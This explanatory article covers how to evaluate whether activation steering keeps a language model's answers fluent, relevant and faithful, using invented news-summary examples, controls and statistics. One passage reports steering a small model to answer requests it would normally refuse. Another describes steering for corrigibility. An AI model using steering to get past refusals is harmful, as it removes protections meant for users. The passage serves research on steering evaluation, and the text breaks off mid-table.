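# Measuring whether activation steering preserves the context and coherence of a language model's answers

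## What activation steering changes, and what it should leave alone

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering its internal numbers while it answers, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used it to make answers more positive, easier to read or more truthful, and to switch a model's refusals on and off. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) places it beside two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering takes little computation compared with fine-tuning, and switching it off restores the original model. But steering that makes an answer cheerful can also garble its grammar, take it off the question or put false statements into it.

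### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects one and adds it to the text.

In each round, the model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to a token's vector from that vector and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of earlier tokens. It then adds the adjustment to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Its values at each layer, one vector per token, are the activations that most steering methods alter. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

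Steering depends on many properties that a person would recognise in a text, such as its sentiment, corresponding roughly to directions in activation space. Moving the activations along one of these directions strengthens the property in what the model writes. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It may well not hold for every concept, layer and model, and Ostermann and colleagues base their argument on the weaker claim that approximate directions are common and stable enough to use. The quality of the approximation matters in practice. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on a Llama 2 model and found steering more reliable where the activations for and against a behaviour separated cleanly along the steering direction.

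### Making a steering vector and applying it

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. To build a vector for a cheerful tone, a developer collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in tone, one cheerful and one gloomy, runs each through the model, and records the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token. The steering vector is the average over the cheerful texts minus the average over the gloomy ones:

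v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

While the model answers, the adaptor then replaces each activation at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way, towards gloom.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the cheerful texts average (3, 1) and the gloomy ones (1, 1), then the steering vector v is (2, 0). At strength 1, an activation of (0.5, 2) becomes (2.5, 2), and its first number is now close to the cheerful average of 3. At strength 5 it becomes (10.5, 2), which is probably far beyond anything either set of texts produced.

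Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, applied this method to summaries of news articles, conversations and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 contrasting samples and tried strengths from −5 to 5. Steering shifted sentiment, topic and readability as intended. Toxicity was harder to induce and appeared only at high strengths, where the text also degraded badly.

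A difference in means captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of texts, including unintended differences. If the cheerful examples are also shorter, the vector will partly encode brevity. Even with well-matched examples, two properties can be linked within the model itself. Braun and colleagues found that steering a Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, while steering its sentiment barely changed toxicity.

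### Adaptors that depend on the input

A fixed steering vector applies the same shift to the activations at every token of every answer. Other steering adaptors vary the shift with the text, and they differ in which aspects of the shift they vary.

A gated adaptor keeps the steering direction and adjusts its strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that when a model is prompted to show a trait, its activations change a lot at some tokens and very little at others. It imitates this pattern with a small learned function that sets the steering strength at each token based on the activation there. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains only the gate. The adaptor in *DIAL* (2026) also makes its edit depend on the instruction and the answer so far.

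A low-rank adaptor learns a small set of directions and computes how far to move along each one from the current activation. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) applies low-rank changes to the parts of the model that compute attention, so the same learned parameters shift the activations differently in different contexts.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the steering vector. The hypernetwork takes a written steering prompt and the internals of the steered model as input, and can generate vectors for steering prompts that never appeared in its training.

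The difference mainly affects how wide a range of prompts a tester needs to cover. A gated or generated push may be mild on the tested prompts and severe on others, so a few good answers are weaker evidence for such an adaptor than they seem.

### Why steering damages text

During training, the layers after the point of intervention learned to work on the activations that ordinary text produces. A small change keeps an activation in or near that range, but a large one moves it well outside, where the later layers were never trained and their output becomes unreliable. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of steering on this assumption. The assumption predicts the paper's measured curves, in which the model's ability to give a sound answer was highest near zero steering strength and declined in both directions.

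Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a method in *In-Distribution Steering*. They objected to a single fixed strength because it is too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Their adaptor models the range of activations that arise from prompts showing the target behaviour, and sets a boundary at the Mahalanobis distance from the centre that covers 95% of the examples. This distance counts a deviation as larger in directions where the data vary little. At each token and each selected layer, the adaptor applies the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary, or the α that comes closest if none can.

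One of their tests steered Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to answer requests that it would normally refuse. An earlier method, MERA, steered with an average strength of 0.28, and the text collapsed. One answer opened with "Here are some common" and broke down into stray repetitions of "here". MERA's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 18.10. In-Distribution Steering had an average strength of 0.12 and a perplexity of 7.85. On another set of prompts, it averaged 0.33, more than MERA had used in the collapse, but perplexity was only 3.98. Average strength alone therefore does not predict how much the text degrades, which fits the idea that the damage depends on where steering moves the activations. On the refusal prompts, a simpler method, a fixed vector at strength 1, changed slightly more of this model's answers than In-Distribution Steering did,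 with lower perplexity.

An unnatural activation isn't necessarily harmful. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under assumptions they consider realistic, steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt could produce. There are only countably many possible prompts, so they lead to only countably many states, and a shifted activation will almost always miss them all. This is true however small the shift. Since gentle steering often leaves the text coherent, the harm must come from how far steering moves the activation.

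Damage can also build up over the length of an answer. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a push at one layer spreads up through the later layers and forward into later tokens, where the adaptor pushes again. The push affects later tokens through the cache, which stores the model's internal results for past tokens for reuse, and through the text itself. If steering leads the model to write "wonderful" after "The closure is", the next word has to follow from "The closure is wonderful", even if someone switches the adaptor off at that point.

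How much the cache contributes depends on the adaptor. The one in *VERS* (2026) acts only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of all tokens. The paper ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model once with steering and once without, and found that the altered states in the cache changed the later tokens very little. Both runs used the same words, so the test could not detect any effect of changed wording, and an adaptor that acts on every token might give a different result. Multiple-choice tests cannot show the slow drift because the model's answer is a single token, so *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) recommends checking multiple-choice findings on open-ended answers.

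As steering strength increases, failures tend to appear in a particular order. Braun and colleagues first saw invented facts that suited the target property, such as good news when steering towards positive sentiment. Loops of repeated words, which anyone would notice at a glance, appeared only at higher strengths.

### Five things that "preserving context" can mean

People who ask whether steering preserves context may have quite different things in mind. An invented example helps to keep them apart. A news site wants its article summaries in a cheerful tone and fits its model with an adaptor for the purpose. The article reads:

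> The tile factory in Easterby will close on 30 June with the loss of 240 jobs. The owners say that energy costs have doubled. The union says it had no warning and will meet managers on Thursday. The council has promised retraining courses.

Asked for a two-sentence summary, the unsteered model writes:

> The Easterby tile factory will close on 30 June with the loss of 240 jobs, because its energy costs have doubled. The union, which says it had no warning, will meet managers on Thursday, and the council has promised retraining courses.

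A good result from the adaptor might be:

> Help is on its way for the 240 people who will lose their jobs when Easterby's tile factory closes on 30 June. The council has promised retraining courses! The factory has been hit by doubled energy costs. The union says it had no warning, and it will meet managers on Thursday.

The tone is odd for the subject, but it is the one requested for the site, and the steering preserved everything else. Each answer below fails in a different way.

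| What should survive | Answer with the cheerful adaptor | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readable language | "Wonderful the factory bright closing, joy and the joy and the happy and the happy." | Nobody could follow it. |
| The question asked | "Easterby is a delightful town! Here are five ideas for a sunny day out by the river." | The English is fine, but this is no summary of the article. |
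| The facts in the prompt | "Great news from Easterby: the tile factory will stay open and all 240 workers will keep their jobs. The union will meet managers on Thursday to celebrate." | It reads as a summary and contradicts the article. |
| The content the unsteered model would have given | "Easterby council has promised retraining courses, a real boost for the town! The union will meet managers on Thursday." | It contradicts nothing in the article, but the closure and the lost jobs have gone. |
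| General ability | To the question of what 240 payments of £2,000 come to: "A splendid £48,000!" | The total is £480,000. |

Readable language covers both fluency (whether the text is grammatical and easy to read, whatever it says) and coherence (whether the sentences make sense together). Studies distinguish the two differently. The garbled answer in the table is only a little worse than real ones. For example, Braun and colleagues print a strongly steered summary of an article on energy bills that mostly alternates between the words "and" and "positive".

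Relevance means keeping to the question, and a model can lose it without obviously changing the subject. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) includes a mathematics problem that asks for the smallest base in which the number written 777 is a fourth power. When steered, two small Qwen models drifted slightly from that question, which led them through faulty reasoning to a wrong answer.

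Faithfulness means agreement with the source text or the earlier conversation. In one article that Braun and colleagues used, the airline Finnair faced criticism over its statements about flying through Ukrainian airspace after the loss of flight MH17. The unsteered summary reported the criticism. With steering towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the summary instead described the airline as winning praise for reassuring its passengers.

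Matching the content of the unsteered answer is a different standard from matching the facts in the prompt. What the answer about retraining courses says is faithful to the article, and its omissions show only when it is compared with the fuller summary or the whole article. The unsteered answer is also sometimes wrong. Braun and colleagues checked 25 summaries by hand at each setting and found four contradictions of the source in the smallest Llama model's summaries before any steering. An adaptor that corrected one of those errors would move the answer away from the unsteered one and closer to the source.

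General ability is how well the model answers prompts for which the target property hardly matters. A site that leaves an adaptor running to make answers cheerful will also receive questions about arithmetic or law, and those answers should be as good as before. Ostermann and colleagues call this specificity, meaning that an adaptation should change what it is meant to change and have little effect on unrelated behaviour.

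### Why "no change" cannot be the goal

An adaptor set to strength zero passes all five tests perfectly but is useless because it leaves the answer unchanged. Effective steering has to change the text. A cheerful summary, for example, must differ from a neutral one in its choice of words, its emphasis and perhaps the order of its facts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that too little strength fails to change the behaviour and too much degrades performance. An evaluator therefore wants to know whether the answer changed in the intended respect and stayed sound in the others.

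Xu and colleagues express that distinction mathematically. For a given prompt, they take two matched answers, one with the target property and one with its opposite, and compute the probability that the model gives to each. The ratio of the two probabilities measures what they call preference. The sum measures what they call utility, the ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer in the right format, whatever its tone. They plot both as logarithms of odds. Suppose, with figures far larger than real ones, that the unsteered model gives the cheerful summary a probability of 0.10 and the gloomy one 0.30. The ratio is 1 to 3 and the sum is 0.40. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.01, the ratio becomes 15 to 1, but the sum drops to 0.16 because some probability has moved to other texts. Some of those texts may be nonsense, but others may be good cheerful summaries in different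 words, and the measure counts both as lost utility.

The calculation also assumes that preference and utility are independent, which is doubtful for the factory article. It contains very little good news, so past a certain point the only way to sound happier is to leave out bad news or invent good news. Braun and colleagues suggest that this kind of conflict between the target property and the source leads models to make things up, and their hand counts give this some support. In 25 summaries by the smallest Llama model, contradictions of the source rose from four to nine with positive sentiment steering and to ten with negative. Steering the same model for readability, which is more a matter of style, gave five in one direction and seven in the other. The samples are small, but an adaptor for tone needs testing on sources whose content conflicts with that tone.

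The newest broad comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the tension is general. It tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Among methods with adjustable strength, side effects, including loss of relevance, generally grew with efficacy. No activation steering method was more effective than the prompting baseline without a larger combined side effect. At low strengths, however, some methods improved scores they were not intended to change, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains. A difference from the unsteered model under the same prompt and settings can therefore be the intended effect, damage or an accidental improvement, and its size alone is not enough to tell which.

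## Setting up a fair comparison

A steered answer can also differ from the unsteered one because the model happened to pick different words. An evaluator needs answers to the same prompts under several conditions to tell these chance differences from the intended effect of steering and from the damage it does. The news site with the cheerful adaptor can serve as the example again.

### Choosing the prompts

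The test needs both prompts that involve the target property and prompts unrelated to it. For the news site, the related prompts are articles to summarise, including many grim ones, where cheerfulness conflicts with the facts. The unrelated prompts are the arithmetic and legal questions that readers also send.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) split its prompts this way when steering a Llama model towards refusing harmful requests and towards disagreeing with leading claims. For one of the two behaviours, its vector raised the score from 0.46 to 1.66 on related prompts and from 0.08 to 0.28 on unrelated ones. The second rise is much smaller, but the score on unrelated prompts should not have changed at all.

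Whether a change on unrelated prompts counts as damage depends on the use. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered a Gemma model towards using analogies, then tested the vector on creative writing prompts that didn't call for them. The answers grew from 49 to 57 tokens and contained more analogies. The paper counts this in the vector's favour, but a company that wanted analogies only in its explanations would count it as damage. Before generating any answers, it's best to write down which prompts the steering should not affect.

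The unrelated prompts should also be varied, because steering can have unexpected side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Evaluators usually check only a few hand-picked measures.

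Prompt language is another thing to vary. Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions. On the smaller Gemma model, the target property was mostly about as strong in the other languages as in English, but steering reduced relevance more in those languages for 11 of 13 methods and fluency more for 9. An English-only test would have measured efficacy roughly correctly but underestimated the side effects.

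### Fixing the sampling settings

Every condition should use the same sampling settings, above all the same temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 throughout. For a real product, it is sensible to test at the temperature the product will use.

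Temperature 0 gives repeatable results but hides near ties. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered a Llama 2 model towards short-sighted choices. The prompt offered a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year. The steered model's answer described it as farsighted and favoured waiting, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so sampling could easily have produced the opposite choice. Before steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

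The answers should be free-form and long enough for slow drift to show, and the evaluator should include failed answers in the analysis. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered the open model OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote long stories, trying to change the share of events that alter relationships between characters. They kept short, cut-off and degenerate stories in their analysis. With the strongest steering towards such events, 8 stories in 100 had disruptive repetition, 5 had degenerated and 7 contained no events, though some stories may have had more than one of these problems. Discarding these stories would have hidden much of the damage.

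### The conditions to run

The evaluator then runs the unsteered model twice, the steered model at several strengths, the model with a random push of equal size, and the unsteered model with a prompt requesting the target property. The table gives invented results for 200 articles. The first unsteered summary of each article is the reference, and the score is the average share of the reference's facts that reappear in the other summary.

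| Condition | Facts that reappear | Explanation that it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, second sample | 84% | The model's answers vary this much anyway. |
| Cheerful adaptor, strength 1 | 76% | |
| Cheerful adaptor, strength 2 | 61% | With strength 1 beside it: the result comes from one badly chosen strength. |
| Random direction, size as at strength 1 | 83% | Any push of this size would do the same. |
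| Random direction, size as at strength 2 | 80% | The same, for the larger push. |
| Unsteered, prompted to be cheerful | 77% | Any cheerful summary would lose as much. |

At strength 1, the steered summary lacks 24% of the facts. A second unsteered summary lacks 16%, because the model does not choose the same facts every time. Steering therefore loses 8 points more than resampling, compared with 7 for a prompt asking for a cheerful summary, so the adaptor does about as well as the prompt. At strength 2, the adaptor loses 23 points more than resampling and 16 more than the prompt. The random push of that size loses only 4 points more than resampling, so most of the adaptor's loss comes from the cheerful direction itself.

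Evaluators often leave out the second unsteered sample, although it is the easiest condition to run. It matters most for measures that compare one text with another, and it later gives a baseline for rescaling similarity scores. In these comparisons, both the second sample and the steered answers need different seeds (the numbers that start the model's random draws) from the reference. If a steered answer shares the reference's seed, the two are identical at strength zero and score 100%, while a second unsteered sample with a different seed scores 84%. For measures that score each answer separately, matching the seeds is harmless and may reduce the noise a little. Jung and colleagues matched their seeds across conditions.

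### Making the random direction

To make the random control, the evaluator draws a vector of random numbers, rescales it to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layer and tokens, with the same strength. In the two-number example, the steering vector (2, 0) has length 2. A random draw of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5, so multiplying it by 4 gives a control of (1.2, −1.6).

Results from random-vector controls vary a lot. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors left the overall score at about 3.22 at every strength tried, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models between Chinese and English, random vectors moved some larger Qwen models substantially towards English. That paper recommends judging a steering result relative to the model's background sensitivity to disturbance. Jung and colleagues' random direction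 lowered the share of relationship events at the two highest strengths. Their steering raised that share by 17 points at the second-highest strength, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone would understate how much the choice of direction mattered.

A comparison with random vectors needs more than one draw, because results can vary widely between draws. *GEMS* (2026) counted how often steering raised the probability of a chosen group of words. Purpose-built vectors did so in about 77% of cases. Random vectors from three seeds averaged about 48%, close to chance, but individual results ranged from 10% to 76%. An evaluator who used a single draw could have concluded that a random vector worked as well as a purpose-built one, or that it strongly suppressed the words.

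Yang and colleagues instead made their control by shuffling the labels on the training examples and taking the difference in means as usual. The resulting vector carries no information about the target property, but it still points in a direction along which real activations vary, which a purely random vector mostly doesn't.

The control is harder to design for adaptors that set their own strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested such an adaptor with random directions and found that they partly succeeded on film-review sentiment but failed on several other tasks, including summarising. The learned strengths evidently produce some of the useful behaviour. To isolate the direction's effect, an evaluator should keep the adaptor's strengths and replace only the direction. Training new strengths for the random direction instead measures how much the strengths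 can achieve without a meaningful direction.

Steering in the reverse direction as well is a useful additional comparison. In Jung and colleagues' pilot, steering a Gemma model in either direction lowered the share of relationship events at higher strengths, and many of the stories degenerated. Someone who had tested only the reverse direction, hoping to reduce such events, might have mistaken the drop for successful steering.

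### Writing a good prompt for the prompted condition

A careless prompt makes the adaptor look better than it is. Yang and colleagues included two prompted conditions, one with a fixed instruction to express the concept and one in which a language model wrote a tailored instruction for each concept. On English prompts with the smaller Gemma model, all on scales from 0 to 2, they found:

| Method | Gain in target property | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
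|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Compared with the fixed prompt, HyperSteer looks nearly competitive on the first two measures. But the tailored prompt produced more of the target property with about a third of the relevance loss. A fair comparison puts as much effort into the prompted condition as into the adaptor, including a few rounds of rewriting on prompts excluded from the final results.

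### Choosing the reference text

Many measures compare the steered answer with some other text, and the choice of text determines which question the score answers.

Comparing the steered answer with the unsteered one shows how much the adaptor changed. This works for any prompt, but it counts the intended change and any corrected mistakes as damage.

When the answer is compared with the prompt, the score depends on whether it still does what the user asked. A cheerful tone doesn't lower the score, and a false statement often doesn't either. The summary in which the factory stays open is wrong, but it is still clearly a summary of that article.

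The source document is the right reference for both that error and omissions, provided the evaluator checks that the answer's claims are in the article and that the article's main facts are in the answer. This reference exists only for tasks that come with a source. Checking against it also doesn't show whether the answer is a decent summary, since a word-for-word copy of the article would pass.

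Comparing the steered answer with a prompted answer that already has the target property comes closest to separating damage from intended change. Both texts are cheerful, so the differences between them largely reflect the extra damage done by steering. But the prompted answer has faults of its own. If the model leaves out the 240 lost jobs when asked to be cheerful, the comparison won't penalize an adaptor that leaves them out too. One answer may also be more cheerful than the other, so the evaluator should compare them at a steering strength where the levels roughly match.

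For the news site, the source article should count most, followed by the prompted answer. Open-ended requests such as "suggest a name for my boat" have no source, and two good answers may have nothing in common, so the prompt is the safest reference.

### The four requirements of Pres and colleagues

Much of this procedure was uncommon in 2024, when Pres and colleagues argued that steering research relied too much on hand-picked demonstrations. They said an evaluation should use open-ended generation, consider the probabilities the model assigns to its words as well as the words it produces, give scores that are comparable across behaviours, and compare results with an informative baseline.

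The first requirement arose from a small case in which the researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, a willingness to let its developers change it. The steered model agreed to authorise a change to its way of speaking when it was given two lettered options, but when asked without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

They then re-evaluated two well-known methods. Contrastive Activation Addition adds an average difference between contrasting examples, much like the difference in means. Inference-Time Intervention shifts selected parts of the attention mechanism towards truthfulness. For each of three behaviours, the researchers took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write answers showing the behaviour and answers opposing it. They measured how much steering raised the model's normalised log-likelihood for the first kind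 and lowered it for the second, focusing on the answers where the unsteered model's preference was weakest.

On the hardest quarter of these answers, Inference-Time Intervention worked as intended, making truthful answers more likely and untruthful ones less likely, each by 0.08. Contrastive Activation Addition did worse. Steering towards short-sightedness made the opposing answers less likely by 0.05, but it also made the short-sighted answers less likely by 0.02. Similarly, the corrigibility vector made the opposing answers less likely by 0.04 and the corrigible ones less likely by 0.01. Pres and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overstated how well some of these interventions worked.

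Their own test only partly met the first requirement, because they scored answers written by GPT-4 rather than by the steered model. The likelihood of GPT-4's answers cannot show whether the steered model's own text would be readable. None of the four requirements covers side effects.

Later work has adopted the list unevenly. Open-ended generation is now normal, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls open-ended generation scored by a judge model "the standard setting for activation steering". Comparison with the unsteered model is also routine, and Yang and colleagues added the prompted and random conditions. They also scored 500 concepts on one three-point scale, which meets the requirement for comparable scores. The model's word probabilities have received less attention. Yang and colleagues and Jung and colleagues judged steering by what the model wrote, while *GEMS* measured probabilities,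 as did Xu and colleagues with their scores for preference and utility.

### Testing at the strength that will be used

An adaptor can have entirely different effects at different strengths, so testing it at one strength is not enough to predict what a weaker push will do. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths, with each strength producing only its own task. One of the tasks was to make answers negative in sentiment.

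In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model toward a different task. Adding them steered it toward a third task unrelated to either.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt optimised them to behave this way and a difference in means might never do so. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better while preserving quality. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how often vectors that nobody designed for the purpose switch tasks like this. Yang and colleagues' strength sweeps look more orderly, with efficacy and side effects generally rising together.

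Even if this effect is uncommon, it means that good results at strengths 1 and 3 do not guarantee a good result at 2. The evaluator therefore has to measure side effects at the strength the product will use, and testing slightly above and below it is a precaution that takes little extra work. If an adaptor sets its own strength, the evaluator should record the range of strengths it used during the test and check that live use stays within it. If a site combines a cheerful adaptor with one for plain language, the evaluator needs to test the two together, even if each has passed alone.

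### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

If we try several strengths and keep the best, its score from that search will tend to be too high to report as the result. Suppose six strengths are equally good, and each measured average has a standard error of 1.4 points, roughly what 200 prompts might give. If the six errors are independent, the highest measured average will be about 1.8 points above the true value on average. Using the same prompts for every strength correlates the errors, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The bias also tends to be larger for an adaptor with more settings to tune, because the search tries more combinations.

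Splitting the prompts before starting keeps the choice of steering strength separate from the reported results. With 300 articles, the site could choose the strength on 100, by any rule, and report results on the other 200. Examples used to build the steering vector belong in neither group. *Don't Lose Focus* chose each method's strength on a validation set for a multiple-choice test. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on the same English prompts they used to report results, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. They kept those strengths for the other languages, so the larger losses of relevance there might come from the change of language, the lack of tuning, or both.

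The random control should go through the same search over layers, strengths and positions as the real vector, because otherwise some of the real vector's lead will come from the tuning. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for particular languages scored 65.87 on a set of mathematics problems, against 62.43 for random vectors of equal length. The paper notes that such a search can partly adapt even a random direction to the task.

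### How large a difference has to be

Even with separate prompts, a small difference may be chance. The calculation starts by subtracting one condition's score from the other's on each prompt. Suppose that the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of their average is then 20 ÷ √200, or about 1.41, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far each way:

1.96 × 20 ÷ √200 ≈ 2.8 points

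In the invented table, the share of facts kept was 8 points lower with the adaptor at strength 1 than in the second unsteered sample. If the differences vary this much, the interval runs from 5.2 to 10.8, so the loss is very probably real. The share was 1 point lower with the adaptor than with the cheerful prompt, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8, so the adaptor may be slightly better than the prompt or nearly 4 points worse. Halving the width of these intervals would take 800 prompts.

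Pairing helps because a hard article tends to lower the score in both conditions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. If the evaluator instead gave each condition its own 200 articles, and the scores in each condition also had a standard deviation of 20, the interval would widen to ±3.9. An evaluator who generates five answers per article should average their scores before calculating with 200 differences, because there are still only 200 articles.

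For comparison, Jung and colleagues found that steering at their second-highest strength raised the share of relationship events by 17.1 points, with a 95% interval from 12.5 to 21.9. That is about ±4.7 from 100 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. All 100 stories came from one prompt, "Write a long story", so the interval reflects random variation on that prompt and doesn't show how well the steering would work on others.

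Testing many measures brings back the problem of lucky results. With 20 measures and no real effects, an average of one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance. Jung and colleagues used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They applied it to the two steering directions within each strength but not across the six strengths.

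## Measuring fluency and coherence

After collecting answers from every condition, an evaluator can start by checking whether they are readable. The measures range from counting repeated words, which takes almost no compute, to having a large model grade every answer. The measures that need little compute detect fewer kinds of damage, but they sometimes detect problems that a judge model misses.

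### Counting repetition

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Take the garbled summary of the factory article:

> Wonderful the factory bright closing, joy and the joy and the happy and the happy.

Its 15 words make 14 pairs. "And the" occurs three times, while "joy and" and "the happy" each occur twice, so four of the pairs are repeats and ten are distinct. Distinct-2 is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. The good cheerful summary has 50 pairs, all different, and scores 1.

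Distinct-2 detects loops well but misses nonsense that doesn't repeat. "Wonderful the factory bright closing" would score the maximum of 1. The score also falls as a text gets longer, because any long text reuses pairs such as "of the". A fair comparison therefore uses stretches of equal length, such as each successive 100 words.

Some studies count four-word sequences instead. This method detects loops and stock sentences while mostly excluding everyday phrases, but it misses short stutters. All 12 four-word sequences in the garbled summary are different, so by this count it contains no repetition.

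Repetition and nonsense can even move in opposite directions. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steered Llama models towards human values such as fairness and tradition, and compared three ways of making and applying the vectors:

| Method | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier sets the smallest sufficient push | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Main direction of difference between paired examples | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
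| Difference in means | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The second method produces less repetition but more gibberish than the first, so measuring only one of these problems would determine which method looks better. Gibberish rates also varied widely between values, which the averages don't show, from 0% when steering towards spirituality to 11.8% when steering towards truthfulness.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

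Cross-entropy measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The evaluator feeds the finished answer to a scoring model, which gives a probability for each token in light of the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer of T tokens, the cross-entropy is

H = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

and perplexity is e^H. Suppose that an answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the scoring model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens.

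The unsteered model should score the answers. Steering raises the probability of the words it puts into the answer, so a steered model tends to give its own damaged text a good score. If the cheerful adaptor raises the probability of another "happy" to 0.6, that token adds only 0.5 to the sum. The unsteered model might give it a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering at the Source*, feeding each steered answer back into the original model. If the adaptors under comparison run on different base models, one outside model should score all the texts, because base models differ in their typical perplexity.

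### How perplexity misleads in both directions

A repetitive answer can get an excellent perplexity score. Suppose a steered answer of 50 tokens repeats one four-token phrase. The first four tokens are unexpected, and each has a negative log-probability of 6. The scoring model then gives every later token a probability of 0.95 because it follows the pattern, which is a negative log-probability of about 0.05. The average is about 0.53 and the perplexity is about 1.7, far lower than for ordinary prose.

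Good text in the requested style can score badly on perplexity. An unsteered model rarely opens a report of job losses with "Help is on its way", so the cheerful summary might have a perplexity of 9 where the neutral one has 6. Ranking by perplexity alone would put the repetitive loop first and the successful answer last.

One partial remedy is to give the scoring model a prompt that requests the target property, so that cheerful wording, for example, is no longer improbable. Evaluators can then compare the perplexity of the steered answers with that of answers written under the same prompt. A large difference in either direction is a warning. But the score now also depends on efficacy, because a fluent but gloomy summary becomes improbable under a prompt that requests cheerfulness.

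Izawa and colleagues tested how well perplexity tracks coherence. They steered a Qwen and a Llama model towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic ones, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the coherence of the answers. Coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they steered towards a persona than away from it. On Qwen, perplexity did not reflect this difference, because it worsened about equally in both directions. On Llama, perplexity roughly tracked the loss of coherence. The judge's definition of coherence also covered hallucination and confusion, so the two measures would have disagreed somewhat in any case.

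A single perplexity figure is therefore weak evidence of fluency. Zheng and colleagues reported 16.05 for their steered text and 13.98 for the unsteered model's, and concluded that the degradation was minimal. They did not name the scoring model or show how much perplexity varied between answers. The gap is 0.14 in cross-entropy, which could come from a slight change of wording in every answer, or from one answer in 20 having a perplexity of about 220, and probably being unreadable, while the rest were unchanged. The method's 17.3% repetition rate may also have lowered the average and hidden other damage.

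Perplexity levels are not directly comparable across studies. The collapsed answers that Vogels and colleagues described had a perplexity of 18.10, not much higher than the figure that Zheng and colleagues considered close to normal. The two studies used different models and prompts, so each figure is meaningful only relative to its own study's baseline.

### KL divergence

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for every possible next token. If P is the steered distribution and Q the unsteered one, the divergence is

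D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

summed over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that just three words could follow "The closure is":

| Next word | Unsteered, Q | Steered, P | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| sad | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| wonderful | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

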